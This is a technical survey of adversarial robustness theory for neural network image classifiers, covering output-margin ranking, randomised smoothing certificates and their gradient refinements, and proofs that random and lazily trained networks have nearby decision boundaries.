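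In tests on ReLU networks, f/g itself has also done well close to the boundary. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested it on 200 inputs that lay between the decision boundaries of two score functions. The linear prediction was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved with network size up to 6.4 million parameters. The inputs had only ten coordinates and were chosen because they lay between two boundaries, so the result may not carry over to typical images.

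### Ranking inputs by output margin

Sometimes it is enough to know which inputs are closest to the boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked whether the output margin can rank inputs by boundary distance without using gradients. They call a network margin-consistent if output margin and boundary distance rank inputs in the same order. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius, some threshold on the output margin perfectly separates the inputs that are robust at that radius from the others.

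A Lipschitz constant K does not guarantee margin consistency, because it only limits the output margin to at most K times the distance to the boundary. If K = 1, an input at distance 1 can have a margin of 0.9 while an input at distance 2 has a margin of 0.1. Ranking inputs by margin would give the same order as ranking them by distance if the average slope on the way to the boundary, f/d, were the same for all inputs.

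Ngnawé and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks that others had trained to be robust, and a few of their own. They estimated the boundary distance of each of the 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. They measured the size of a change by the most it alters any pixel value. As a check, they compared the share of images with an estimated distance above 8/255 to the accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

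The Kendall rank correlation between output margin and estimated distance was as high as 0.86. At that value, about 93% of image pairs have the same order in both rankings. For most of the networks, the output margin was therefore a good way to detect inputs vulnerable to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues could also use it to estimate a network's accuracy under attack by attacking only a small part of the test set.

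Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had much weaker correlations, although both were trained for robustness. On these networks, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged many robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues improved the ranking by training an additional model that uses the network's internal features to predict the distance. Someone who wants to use the output margin to find vulnerable images therefore has to measure distances on a sample of inputs first. Even a high correlation on that sample doesn't certify any single input.

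## Noise smoothing as a source of gradient bounds, 2019 to 2020

For deep networks, the computable bounds on K and L are usually too loose to certify much unless training keeps them small. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the network with a new classifier, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on them, and returns the most frequent label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call the original network the base classifier and the new one the smoothed classifier. Two other groups had already derived certificates for smoothed classifiers, but with smaller radii.

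### Why averaged votes change slowly

Let v(x) be 1 if the base classifier gives x the label A, and 0 otherwise. This function jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The vote share p(x) is the probability that the base classifier labels x + ε as A, where ε is Gaussian noise with independent coordinates of standard deviation σ. If x moves by much less than σ, the distribution of x + ε stays almost the same, so the vote share hardly changes.

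For example, suppose the base classifier assigns label A to positive real numbers only. The vote share for A is then p(x) = Φ(x/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Smoothing has turned the base classifier's jump at 0 into an S-shaped curve with a steepest slope of about 0.4/σ.

In general, moving x only moves the centre of the Gaussian, so we can differentiate the Gaussian density instead of v. This gives

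∇p(x) = E[v(x + ε) ε]/σ²

where E denotes the average over the noise. To bound the slope in the direction of a unit vector u, let z = ε·u/σ, which is a standard normal variable. The slope is the average of v·z, divided by σ. For a given vote share p, this average is largest if the votes for A are exactly the ones with the highest z, meaning those with z above −Φ⁻¹(p). It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. Hence

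‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)))/σ

The bound is 0.40/σ at a vote share of 0.5, 0.18/σ at 0.9 and 0.03/σ at 0.99.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, removed the gradient bound's dependence on p by applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the density cancels by the chain rule, and Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. In the example, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) equals x/σ, so its slope is exactly 1/σ everywhere.

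### The Cohen radius

Let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the winning label A and a rival B. The function f = Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) is a score in the usual sense, because it is positive exactly where A gets more votes than B. Each term has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so K = 2/σ is valid for the difference. The certificate f/K is then

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The distance bound is smallest for the rival class with the most votes, so no other rival affects the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

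Without the transformation, we would have to use the steepest possible slope, 0.4/σ, at every vote share. The certified radius in this example would then be only 0.50, and it would be at most 0.63 even with a unanimous vote. With the transformation, the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

Cohen and colleagues had derived the radius differently, by finding the worst base classifier for a given change to the input among all those with the observed vote shares. This worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. The derivation also shows that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. If the base classifier is linear with two labels, smoothing leaves its labels unchanged and the radius equals the distance to the boundary.

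### Sampling, confidence and accuracy

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower confidence limit for p_A and replaced p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a 50-layer network on ImageNet.

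The confidence limit makes the radius depend on the number of samples. If σ = 0.5 and 90 of 100 votes are for A, the lower limit is about 0.78 and the certified radius is 0.38. With 90,000 of 100,000 votes the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if p_A were known to be 0.9. Large radii need many more samples, because even a unanimous sample doesn't prove that p_A = 1. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius is 3.8σ, and ten times as many votes raise it only to about 4.3σ.

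Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 samples. The procedure abstains if the leading label's advantage is not statistically significant, which happened on 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause an abstention by moving an image to a point where the top two labels get nearly equal votes.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier labels every real number A except those between 0.1 and 0.101. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, A's vote share is about 0.9992, which gives a certified radius of 1.58, even though the base classifier's boundary is only 0.1 away.

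For smoothing to work well, the base classifier also has to recognise very noisy images. An ImageNet image with 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, while the certified radii are around 0.5. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base networks on noisy images. They report these results for ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
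|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it also destroys information in the image and so lowers accuracy.

Salman and colleagues kept the certificate and improved the training. They searched for adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier, added noise to them, and trained the base network on the results. The table compares the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four radii.

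| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| Noise and adversarial examples | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |

Training on adversarial examples of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates. These percentages are well above those for Entesari and colleagues' curvature-trained networks, but those networks were smaller and their certificates hold with certainty.

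### Adding the gradient of the vote share

The Cohen radius has to hold for the worst case, a linear base classifier, which has the largest possible gradient, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, for its vote share p. If the actual gradient is smaller, the base classifier is not linear, and a larger radius may be valid.

The vote share also has a Lipschitz gradient. The second derivative of p in the direction u is the average of v·(z² − 1), divided by σ². Its absolute value is largest when A gets either exactly the votes with z above 1 or below −1, or exactly the others, which gives L = 0.48/σ². With two labels, we can use p − 1/2 as the score in the certificate formula for a Lipschitz gradient. A vote share of 0.8 with zero gradient then certifies a radius of 1.11σ, compared with 0.84σ without gradient information.

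This L also gives attack guarantees, which the Cohen radius does not. But the condition g² ≥ 2Lf can hold only for vote shares below about 0.64, because the gradient bound falls as the vote share rises.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues, in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), and Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), independently found the largest Euclidean radius that can be certified from the vote share and the gradient norm. In the worst case, the inputs labelled A form a slab between two parallel boundaries perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient is zero, x lies midway between the boundaries.

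This worst case explains why the gradient helps so little. The gradient can be zero even when the votes against A come from only two opposite sides, half from each. An attacker who moves towards one side then faces nearly the same situation as with half as many opposing votes and no gradient information. The table gives the radii calculated from the theorem, in units of σ.

| Vote share | Cohen radius | Radius with zero gradient | Cohen radius with half the opposing votes |
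|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The gain is largest when the gradient is zero, but even then it is less than σ/2. No formula can give larger radii from the same information.

### Estimating that gradient

Sampling reduces the gain further, because a certificate needs an upper confidence limit on the gradient norm. Levine and colleagues rejected averaging the base network's gradients because the samples can miss a small region where the slope is very steep, as they can with CLEVER.

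They instead used the formula for ∇p, which requires only the noise and the votes. To estimate the squared gradient norm, they computed the dot product of each pair of independent noise vectors, replaced it with zero unless both noisy copies received the label A, averaged the results and divided by σ⁴. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates. Even on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the radii did not improve significantly with fewer than 10 million samples per image.

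Mohapatra and colleagues found an estimator whose sample requirement grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates. They applied it to the networks of Cohen and colleagues, using 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. The Euclidean certificates improved only marginally.

The gains were larger for other kinds of change. Gradient information extends the certified region, which is otherwise a ball, farther in directions that do not point straight against the gradient. It can therefore certify more when an attacker can change only the red channel of an image, or when the 1-norm measures the change. For the 1-norm alone, smoothing with uniform noise still gave better certificates than smoothing with Gaussian noise.

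Mohapatra and colleagues also proved that the vote share's value and all its derivatives at one input determine the vote share everywhere. In principle, knowing all of them would give the exact region in which A keeps more than half the votes, but even estimating the full gradient vector would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image.

Levine and colleagues proposed dipole smoothing, a variant that avoids estimating the gradient. It tests x − ε along with every noisy copy x + ε. If the base classifier does not predict A at either point, a move in one direction cannot bring the input closer to both, so the certificate can be larger. The number of samples does not depend explicitly on the number of coordinates. With a million samples per image, the method gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly for images with small radii.

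### Smoothing a network with a bounded gradient

The worst-case base classifiers in these proofs switch abruptly between labels. Bounding the base network's gradient rules this out. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, averaged a score between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant K instead of a vote. The steepest such score under smoothing is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope K. At its centre, the averaged slope is K times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp, so the averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most

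K(2Φ(1/(2Kσ)) − 1)

The combined bound is less than both K and 0.4/σ, the bound from smoothing alone. The improvement is greatest when K and 0.4/σ are equal. For example, with K = 1 and σ = 0.4, each is 1 and the combined bound is 0.79. This 21% reduction makes the certified radius about 26% larger.

To test this, Delattre and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network built to have K = 1 and chose σ so that the two separate bounds were equal.

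| Source of the bound | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 52.83% | 38.13% | 0.33 |
| K | 52.98% | 38.32% | 0.49 |
| Both | 56.58% | 43.76% | 0.42 |

The combination certified more images at both radii, but its average radius was smaller than that of the certificate from K alone. The paper attributes the smaller average to the correction for sampling error, which the certificate from K does not need.

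A small K also reduces the sampling error, because the variance of the base score under noise is at most σ²K². This creates what Delattre and colleagues call the Lipschitz–variance–margin trade-off. Turning the network's outputs into a single vote gives the winning label the largest lead, but the result can vary greatly from sample to sample, as when a score fluctuates slightly around 0.5 and the votes switch between 0 and 1. Softmax avoids this amplification but gives a smaller lead.

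The method tries several conversions on the same samples, corrects each lead using its measured variance, and picks the conversion with the largest corrected lead. It raised the certified accuracy of an existing system that removes noise from images before classifying them, from 58.25% to 60.22% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 51.55% to 53.85% at radius 1 on ImageNet. The choice of conversion can differ between inputs, so each certificate applies to a classifier that keeps the chosen conversion throughout the ball. Picking the best of several estimates also increases the chance of error unless the confidence level is adjusted for it.

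Delattre and colleagues also found that replacing p_B with 1 − p_A can greatly reduce the certified radius when the noise is strong. On a sample of ImageNet images with σ = 0.5, the radius was 1.28 when they estimated p_B and 0.59 when they used 1 − p_A. If A gets 45% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, using 1 − p_A certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.29.

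*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) likewise shows that a smaller Lipschitz constant for the base classifier makes the averaged score smoother and the certified radius larger. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives radii from a Lipschitz constant that holds only near the input. The gain in radius is greatest when the vote is close. This suggests that certified radii are smaller than the changes attacks need partly because the certificates allow for base classifiers that are more abrupt than trained networks.

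In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still list randomised smoothing among the main certification methods, because it works with any base model and needs only the model's predicted labels. They say its main drawbacks, compared with networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant, are that it needs more computation and its guarantee is probabilistic. Those networks can certify an input with a single evaluation.

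## Proofs that random networks have nearby boundaries, 2020 to 2022

Certificates need an upper bound on the gradient, but a large gradient that changes little nearby proves that the decision boundary is close. Between 2020 and 2022, four papers used this idea to prove that almost every network with random weights has adversarial examples. Random networks are useful to study because training starts from random weights, and because researchers can use probability theory to describe the gradients without computing them for each network.

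An earlier explanation of adversarial examples relied on the distribution of the inputs. For any classifier on a high-dimensional sphere, if two decision regions each cover a fixed share of the surface, almost every point lies close to the boundary between them. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that people solve the same tasks without this weakness, so the interesting cases are those where some robust classifier exists. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, add that the argument does not explain why a simple gradient step finds adversarial examples so easily.

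### The √d scaling argument

Here d stands for the number of input coordinates, as in these papers, and d(x) for the boundary distance. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of k units and activation function ψ:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))/√k

The coordinates of each weight vector w_i are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, so the vector has length about 1. Each a_i is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, which corresponds to coordinates of size about 1. Each w_i·x is then a standard normal variable.

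The output is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k. Such a sum typically has size √k, so the output is of order 1 at any width. With ReLU, the output's root mean square is √(1/2), or about 0.71.

The gradient is the sum of the vectors a_iψ′(w_i·x)w_i, also divided by √k. These vectors have random signs and length at most about 1, so the gradient norm g is of order 1. With ReLU, about half of the units are active, so the norm is again about 0.71. The normalised margin |f|/g then behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is below 2 in 95% of cases.

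The proof also requires that the gradient barely change over such a distance. For a smooth activation function, the Hessian is the sum of the matrices a_iψ″(w_i·x)w_iw_iᵀ, divided by √k. In a fixed direction, the squared component of w_i is about 1/d, so the curvature is of order 1/d. The curvature is larger in directions that happen to fit the weights, but if k is at least d, it is only of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore changes by a small fraction of its norm over a distance of order 1. A step of that order along the gradient, in the direction that brings the score towards zero, changes the label.

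With d = 10,000, the input has length 100, so a change of length 1 is about 1% of that, up to constants. If the change is spread evenly, each coordinate changes by 0.01. If f = g = 1 and L = 1/√d = 0.01, the quadratic bound guarantees a label change within 1.005, very close to the normalised margin of 1.

For ReLU networks without bias terms, the factor √d also has a geometric explanation. Doubling the input doubles the output, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses this identity. Dividing |f(x)| by g‖x‖ gives the normalised margin as a share of the input's length, which equals the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. In a random network the gradient points in a random direction, so its cosine with a fixed input is typically about 1/√d.

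Bubeck and colleagues tested the prediction on 100 random networks for each setting, with 100 random inputs per network. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a step along the gradient changed the label of every input. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, or a length of about 14 for ReLU, which is twice the length of an input with d = 50. The gradient norm and the smallest successful multiple of the gradient stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, which is better evidence for the theory. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly, but d and k had to be larger before the step changed every label.

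### Five theorems compared

Each of the five theorems in the table below states that, for a fixed input, an attack succeeds for almost all random weights. Daniely and Schacham show that this implies that, for any distribution of inputs, most inputs have a nearby boundary in most networks. The table gives the length of the attack for inputs of length √d.

| Theorem | Hidden layers | Widths | Activation | Attack |
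|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | Gradient flow, length at most of order √(log d) |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in d | Smooth | One step, order 1 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | From about d log² d to exp(d^0.24) | ReLU | One step, order 1 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Smallest width above a power of the logarithm of the largest | ReLU | One step, order 1 |
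| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed number | All growing with d, no upper limit | Almost any non-constant function | One step, growing as slowly as desired |

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their result holds even when the layers don't shrink. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer at most widths, except when the width is close to the input dimension. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks with more layers.

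Both later proofs still required the widths to be less than exponential in a power of d. Montanari and Wu call this limit puzzling because it left open whether extremely wide networks are more robust, even though they generalise similarly. Their theorem shows that they are not more robust. For networks with one hidden layer and Lipschitz activation functions, they also bound the probability that a step of constant length succeeds.

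For general activation functions, the effect of a small change to the input can depend on the input's length. Montanari and Wu give the example max(t − 1, 0), which is zero for t below 1. If the input is much shorter than √d, every hidden unit receives a value far below 1, so the output is zero and a small change to the input has no effect.

These theorems describe how the distance scales, but their conditions can exclude networks of ordinary size, for which the evidence comes from experiments. With all unspecified constants set to 1 and d = 10,000, the ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues requires a width of at least 850,000 and at most about 300, so no network satisfies it. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues raises the logarithm of the largest width to the power 240 for each hidden layer. With one hidden layer and all widths equal to 10,000, the smallest width would have to exceed about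 10²³¹. Montanari and Wu bound the probability of failure by a sum of terms, one of which is a constant times d^(−1/4). At d = 10,000, that term is 0.1 times the constant.

### How the proofs handle ReLU

The curvature argument does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a hidden unit switches on or off. Daniely and Schacham instead prove that the gradient norm is at least some β throughout a ball around the input. Gradient flow then reaches the boundary within a length of f/β, no matter how the gradient changes direction.

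The lower bound β on the gradient norm comes from writing the gradient as the product of the weight matrices, with the columns that belong to inactive units set to zero. Each matrix has many more columns than rows because the layers shrink. Even if only a fixed share of the columns remains, such a random matrix maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius. The product does the same with a smaller radius, so β is positive. Moving the input a distance of order √(log d) turns off only about log d of the units that were clearly active, so enough columns remain at every point within that distance of the input.

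Bubeck and colleagues show instead that the jumps in the gradient are small in total, and use the inequality for gradients of bounded variation. If an input of length 100 moves by 1 in a direction unrelated to the weights, the input vector rotates by at most about 0.01 radians. Each hidden unit therefore switches with probability at most about 0.01/π, or 0.3%. The switching units' contributions have random signs, so together they change the gradient by about √0.003, or 0.06, which is 8% of the gradient's norm.

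But the attack steps along the gradient, which does depend on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for all steps up to a given length. They cover the ball of possible steps with a fine grid and show that the gradient is very unlikely to change much at any grid point. At most 4d units switch between a grid point and the steps near it. Any 4d of the k units contribute at most about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to a logarithmic factor, which is why k has to be larger than d. A wider network also requires a finer grid, which leads to the upper limit on the width.

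For networks with several layers, Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per hidden layer. Each term combines the switching in that layer with the gradients of the parts of the network before and after it. The number of grid points they need depends on the narrowest earlier layer, because the image of the ball of possible steps has no more dimensions than that layer has units. They count switching units, as Daniely and Schacham do, when a layer is not much wider than this bottleneck, and adapt the two-layer proof by Bubeck and colleagues when it is much wider.

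Montanari and Wu need no grid, because they only have to prove that the score is nearly linear along the gradient. This is difficult because the gradient and the score depend on the same weights. However, the value w_i·x that a hidden unit receives depends only on the part of w_i parallel to x. The perpendicular part is independent of this value, so they can treat it as freshly drawn even after fixing which units are active. Repeating this kind of argument gives the probability distribution of the score after a step along the gradient. For one hidden layer, a step of s times the gradient moves the score towards zero by about s times the mean square of ψ′. This holds at any large width, which removes the upper limit on width.

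### Very deep networks

All five theorems keep the number of layers fixed as d grows, and the distance bound of Bartlett and colleagues can increase exponentially with depth. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. If a random ReLU network is sufficiently wide and has at least d³ hidden layers, then with probability at least 90% its output is nearly the same for all inputs on the unit sphere. The output then has the same sign everywhere on the sphere, so moving the input along the sphere cannot change the label.

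This happens because each random ReLU layer turns different inputs towards a common direction. If θ is the angle between two inputs, the cosine of the angle between their images after one wide layer is about

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine of the angle between their representations rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. After enough layers, the network barely distinguishes the inputs.

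Montanari and Wu note that this example depends on the network giving almost every input the same label. If both labels cover a fixed share of the sphere, the older argument about high-dimensional spheres still proves that most inputs are near the boundary. But the score becomes rougher as depth increases, so a single gradient step may no longer reach the boundary.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) also uses this kind of geometry, specifically that of rotations in d dimensions, instead of gradients. It derives adversarial examples for random ReLU convolutional networks of any constant depth and any width. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at different positions in the input. Daniely and Schacham had conjectured that their result carries over to these networks.

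### Training that stays close to the starting weights

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the proofs for random weights do not apply to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with images rescaled to length 28. By the scaling argument, distances should be of order 1, because 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, 784. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away.

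Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved a similar result for one kind of trained network. Very wide networks can fit their training data while each hidden unit's weight vector moves by only about 1/√k. Theorists call this lazy training and assume it in many proofs that wide networks learn successfully.

With inputs of length 1 and weights of variance 1, each w_i·x is still a standard normal variable, but the gradient norm is of order √d. Suppose each weight vector moves by at most C/√k during training. Each unit's contribution to the output then changes by at most C/k, and the whole output changes by at most C. This can change labels, because the output is of order 1, but the gradient norm remains of order √d. With ReLU and d = 10,000, the gradient norm is about 71, so an output of 1 can reach zero after a step of about 0.014,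 or 1.4% of the input's length.

The theorem holds simultaneously for all networks within this distance of the starting weights, whatever the training data or algorithm. So for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, with high probability, at least 90% of inputs are either already misclassified or can be made so by a change of order 1/√d. The theorem also covers networks whose hidden weights have all grown by the same factor, since this does not change the labels.

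The proof requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). With the constants set to 1, no width satisfies both bounds until d is about 3 million. In experiments on trained networks, though, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell sharply when the permitted change was of order 1/√d. Accuracy under attack was higher when they let the weights move further from their starting values.

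### The bias of gradient descent

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, do not assume that the weights stay close to their starting values. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer that classify every training example correctly. If gradient flow continues to reduce the usual logistic loss, the weights keep growing, but earlier work shows that their direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

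minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ contains all weights and biases, and y_i is the correct label, 1 or −1. This tendency is an example of implicit bias, in which the training method favours some of the many networks that fit the data. For a linear classifier without a bias term, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. For a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small is not the same as keeping the boundary far from the examples.

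Vardi and colleagues show this with training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They first construct a robust network with one hidden unit per example. Each unit is active at its own example and inactive at all others, so the gradient at an example comes from a single unit and is small. If no inner product between two examples exceeds cd in absolute value, the network's label for an example changes only if the example is moved by more than (1 − c)√d/4. With d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, this distance is 22.5, and the inputs have length 100.

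Networks found by gradient flow are much less robust. If each label has a fixed share of the N training examples, a change of order √(d/N) flips the predicted label of every training example. A linear classifier for perpendicular examples has the same scaling. Its weight vector, the sum of y_ix_i/d over all examples, gives every example a score of 1 or −1. The norm of this vector is √(N/d), because every example adds to it. The distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by this norm, 1/√(N/d) = √(d/N). A network with a hidden layer can avoid this decrease in distance as N grows by handling each example separately, but the implicit bias of gradient flow leads to a network that doesn't do this.

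The attack moves each example along the same vector, the sum of all y_ix_i, with the sign depending on the label. This direction depends only on the training data, so it works for every network width and every starting point of training, provided training reaches such a limit. This helps explain why some adversarial changes work on many images and on different networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that random ReLU networks with one hidden layer also have a universal direction, the sum of all a_iw_i.

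The theorem limits the number of training examples, N. Even if the examples are exactly perpendicular, N can be at most about d/3, or 3,333 for d = 10,000. For random inputs, the limit is only of order √d/log d, and the guaranteed change is of order d^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. An extension allows any number of examples but limits how many have y_i f(x_i) = 1. In experiments with many more examples than coordinates, Vardi and colleagues found that moving inputs along the same direction still changed almost all labels.

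Later work shows that the direction of the bias depends on the data and the activation function. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites further settings, found by Frei and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, in which gradient flow leads to networks that are less robust than they could be. In contrast, Min and Vidal proved in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) that gradient flow finds a network with a certified radius of constant order when the data is clustered and the activation is a polynomial version of ReLU. Training can therefore produce a robust network without adversarial examples.

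### Which assumptions adversarial training breaks

All training breaks the assumption that the weights are random, but adversarial training also adds pressure to increase the distance to the boundary. In a ReLU network without biases, increasing this distance requires changing the angle between the gradient and the input. At d = 10,000, the absolute cosine of this angle is typically about 0.01 in a random network. It has to rise to about 0.1 if the network is to withstand changes of 10% of the input's length while staying nearly linear around its inputs.

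The result on lazy training would apply to adversarial training if the weights stayed close enough to their starting values. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier convergence proof for adversarial training, by Gao and colleagues (2019), assumes that a robust network exists this close to the starting weights. Their own theorem suggests that this assumption may be false. If it is false, successful adversarial training of such networks has to move the weights further, and there is some evidence that it does. The neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly fitting one input affects the output at another, stays fixed under lazy training, but *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) cites a finding that adversarial training leads to a different kernel than ordinary training does.

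The theorem of Vardi and colleagues assumes that training minimises the loss only at the original examples, whereas adversarial training minimises it at altered examples that change as the network learns. The condition y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 at the original inputs then no longer describes the limit of training, so the proof does not establish the direction or length of the attack.

Whether the network remains nearly linear depends on the attack used in training. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on single-step gradient attacks can resist those attacks but still fail against multi-step ones. At inputs where this happens, the gradient does not predict how the score changes between the input and the boundary. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, training against stronger attacks made the loss less curved. The linear approximation then becomes more accurate, but the score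 is no longer small compared with the gradient, so the boundary can be farther away than in a random network.

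## Lower bounds on the fooling rate under Lipschitz gradients, 2022 to 2023

The theorems on random networks guarantee a nearby boundary for most inputs in most networks with random weights. For a given network, Dohmatob and colleagues derived lower bounds on the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the network by changing the input by at most a fixed amount. The bounds depend on the distribution of scores and gradients among the inputs, and they also cover attackers who can change the input only in certain directions. The work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a corrected version in 2023.

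### From one input to many

Suppose first that the gradient size is at least β throughout the positive region. Each positive input x then lies within f(x)/β of the boundary, so an attacker with budget ε can fool every positive input with a score of at most βε. If X is a random input from the positive region, then

fooling rate at ε ≥ P(f(X) ≤ βε)

For example, let β = 2 and ε = 0.5. If 40% of positive inputs score at most 1, the fooling rate is at least 40%. We can compute this bound by counting scores, without running an attack. An upper bound K on the gradient gives an upper bound on the fooling rate, because no input with a score above Kε can be fooled. If K = 5 and 75% of positive inputs score at most 2.5, the fooling rate is between 40% and 75%.

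A trained network may have a small gradient at some inputs, which violates the condition. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore also use a weaker version, which requires g ≥ β for all but a fraction γ of the positive inputs. We can estimate γ by computing gradients at a sample of inputs. But this version does not constrain the gradient between an input and the boundary, so we also need a limit on how quickly the gradient changes.

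### Attacks within a subspace

Attackers often cannot see a network's weights, so they have to learn about its gradient by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Some of these black-box attacks need surprisingly few queries. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a 2019 attack on ImageNet classifiers that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. This suggests that attackers can find adversarial examples even when they search only a small part of the input space.

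Let n be the number of input coordinates, and suppose every change must lie in a k-dimensional subspace V. The shortest such change that alters the label has length d_V(x), which is at least d(x) and may be infinite. How useful V is to the attacker depends on its alignment a with the gradient at x. This alignment is the length of the gradient's projection onto V divided by the gradient size g, so it is 1 if V contains the gradient and 0 if V is perpendicular to it.

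The linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has the gradient (3, 4), and the input (3, 4) is at distance 4 from the decision boundary. If an attacker can change only the first coordinate, the alignment is 3/5 = 0.6, and the attacker needs a change of 4/0.6 = 20/3, or about 6.67. For every linear score, d_V(x) = m(x)/a, where m(x) = f(x)/g is the normalised margin.

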